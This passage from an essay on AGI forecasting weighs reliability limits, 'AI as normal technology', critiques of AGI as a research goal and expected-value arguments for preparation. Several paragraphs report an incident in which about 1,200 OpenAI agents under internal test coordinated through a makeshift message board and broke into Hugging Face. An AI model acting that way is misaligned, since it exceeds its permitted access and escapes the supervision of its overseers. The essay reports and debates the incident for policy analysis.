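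The same feedback loop makes low adoption elsewhere a poor argument against short timelines. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers by the European think tank CFG, points out that AI could speed up science without widespread adoption or perfect reliability. A few thousand researchers at AI companies could use it intensively while most offices hardly used it.

It is less clear that AI can do the whole of a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues report that one automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of leading agents on open-ended AI research in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgment. Wiblin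 similarly counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers are trying to measure this gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where the AIs have to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

Unreliability is a second link between usefulness and generality, because it limits both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models and found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models gave different results when they repeated a task, did worse when someone reworded a request, and often failed to recognise when they were likely to succeed. The result needs repeating on today's newer models.

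The same fault weakens a claim of AGI more than it reduces a tool's usefulness. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has only a 36% chance of completing a 20-step job (0.95²⁰). To reach 90%, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right. The accountant can accept a 70% success rate because she checks every draft, but a system meant to replace her would have to find its own mistakes.

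Better reliability would help her too. Suppose she spends 5 of her 25 minutes on the request and 20 on checking. If the agent could reliably tell her which drafts had failed, she could skip checking those, and her average time would fall from 43 minutes to 37. Evidence that agents had learned to do this would be good news for buyers, and forecasters would have reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner.

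### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may be as important as electricity, but they expect its largest effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which happens at its own speed. A model that could draft a perfect contract would not change court procedures or persuade a cautious law firm to reorganise.

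They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving rapidly, so neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They also doubted that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they believe many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

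Narayanan has since qualified the framework, telling machine-learning researchers in July that it is correct unless and until there is a break with the past, for example through self-improving AI. Because the framework assumes no such break, it can't be used as evidence that one won't happen.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a better objection. The guide argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when about 1,200 of them coordinated through a makeshift message board, as Chan and colleagues describe.

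Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that stronger controls around the agents would have prevented the break-in, which fits their emphasis on safeguards outside the model. They have also made the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### AGI as a research goal

Some critics object to AGI as a goal, whatever its date. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, identify six problems that talk of AGI makes worse:

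- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue.
- Generality debt: the promise that a system will do everything lets its developers put off deciding what it is for.
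- Normalised exclusion: the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, get little say.

They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and wider participation in choosing them. Specific goals would also make usefulness easier to judge. A hospital can test whether a product halves the time doctors spend on discharge letters without adding errors, but it can't test whether the product is a step towards general intelligence.

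Researchers could instead try to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that some careful definitions avoid several of the problems, and they don't rule out further improvement. But they argue that people will project hopes and fears onto "intelligence" and "generality" however well researchers define them, because the words carry so many associations. They also think a single unifying goal conflicts with the variety they want.

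However, generality has clear practical benefits. Companies now sell the same general-purpose models for writing code, drafting contracts and solving mathematical problems, which counts in favour of pursuing general methods. The forecasting question would also remain if people stopped using the word "AGI", because companies would still be trying to build such systems. Forecasters could follow the advice to be specific by asking when AI will be able to run a research project or do a particular job, as some already do.

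### Speed and scale, or direction?

The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to sceptics but thinks they concede more than they realise. In November 2026, he described what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He says responsible sceptics have good reasons to expect slower self-improvement, less powerful systems and more gradual change, but their best arguments don't dispute that AI is heading in this direction.

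Williams also thinks that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, so the sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right. Extraordinary changes are rare, which justifies a low prior, but only evidence that would be impossible if AGI were coming could reduce the forecast to zero, and nobody has such evidence.

A forecast that gets the direction right is less useful if its timing is badly wrong. Herbert Simon was right in 1960 that machines would take over more human work, but a company that planned for his 1985 deadline would have wasted its money. For a student choosing a course or an investor building a power station, timing may be all that matters. Williams's argument is more useful to governments that can prepare gradually, because if AI eventually automates much of its own development, someone will need to know how to supervise it.

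### Does talk of imminent AGI mislead policymakers?

Other sceptics dispute the direction, or at least deny that anyone has evidence for it. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They argue that nobody can say exactly how to build AGI, because anyone who knew would have built it already. In their view, the ability to write and debug code is not enough, and progress may depend on discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made.

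They believe that the mistake does practical harm. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. A government that tolerates those emissions because it expects AGI to solve climate change is relying on technology that may arrive too late or never. They also object to the claim that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in the Hugging Face incident. They think the phrase hides the responsibility of OpenAI, which had removed many safeguards and left the agents running for weeks without adequate supervision.

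Hattiangadi and colleagues' case against Chan and colleagues is partly unfair. They write that the paper predicts full automation of AI research by 2028, but Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take full automation within a few years seriously. Chan and colleagues also discuss most of the bottlenecks that Hattiangadi and colleagues raise.

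Hattiangadi made the same argument in a video. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) raises the more basic objection that the argument would justify dismissing every technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

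Not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that it won't be built soon, because people usually don't know how until shortly before they build it. Suppose there is an 85% chance that nobody knows how to build AGI in 2026 if it will arrive by 2039, and a 100% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85, which lowers a 20% forecast of AGI by 2039 to about 18%. That is a reason for modest doubt, but it doesn't make the probability "vanishingly slim", which is how Hattiangadi and colleagues describe the risk of an AI catastrophe.

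The policy points hold without such a strong conclusion. Emissions from data centres do the same damage whether AGI is five years away or fifty, and OpenAI was responsible for supervising its test in either case.

### Preparing for a modest chance

AGI can be worth preparing for even if it isn't likely. 80,000 Hours compares the disagreement over AGI to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A sensible passenger would not treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

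A measure is worth taking if the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent, is greater than its cost. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrived by 2039, but would do nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. Our forecaster's estimate moved between 18% and 23% as the evidence came in, so she should have supported the programme throughout. If the programme cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and she should have opposed it throughout.

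The aeroplane comparison makes the choice look too easy, because a passenger loses little by taking another flight, while stopping AI development would delay useful tools and any medical advances they bring. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. People can also use the rule to justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, so supporters of a measure need to show that it would prevent the harm.

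Measures that help on either view are easier to defend. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report standard figures on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reducing uncertainty should be a main aim of AI policy, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to test regularly whether agents can do AI research. Such reports and tests would cost far less than halting development, and their findings could change forecasts much more than another announcement or expression of doubt.
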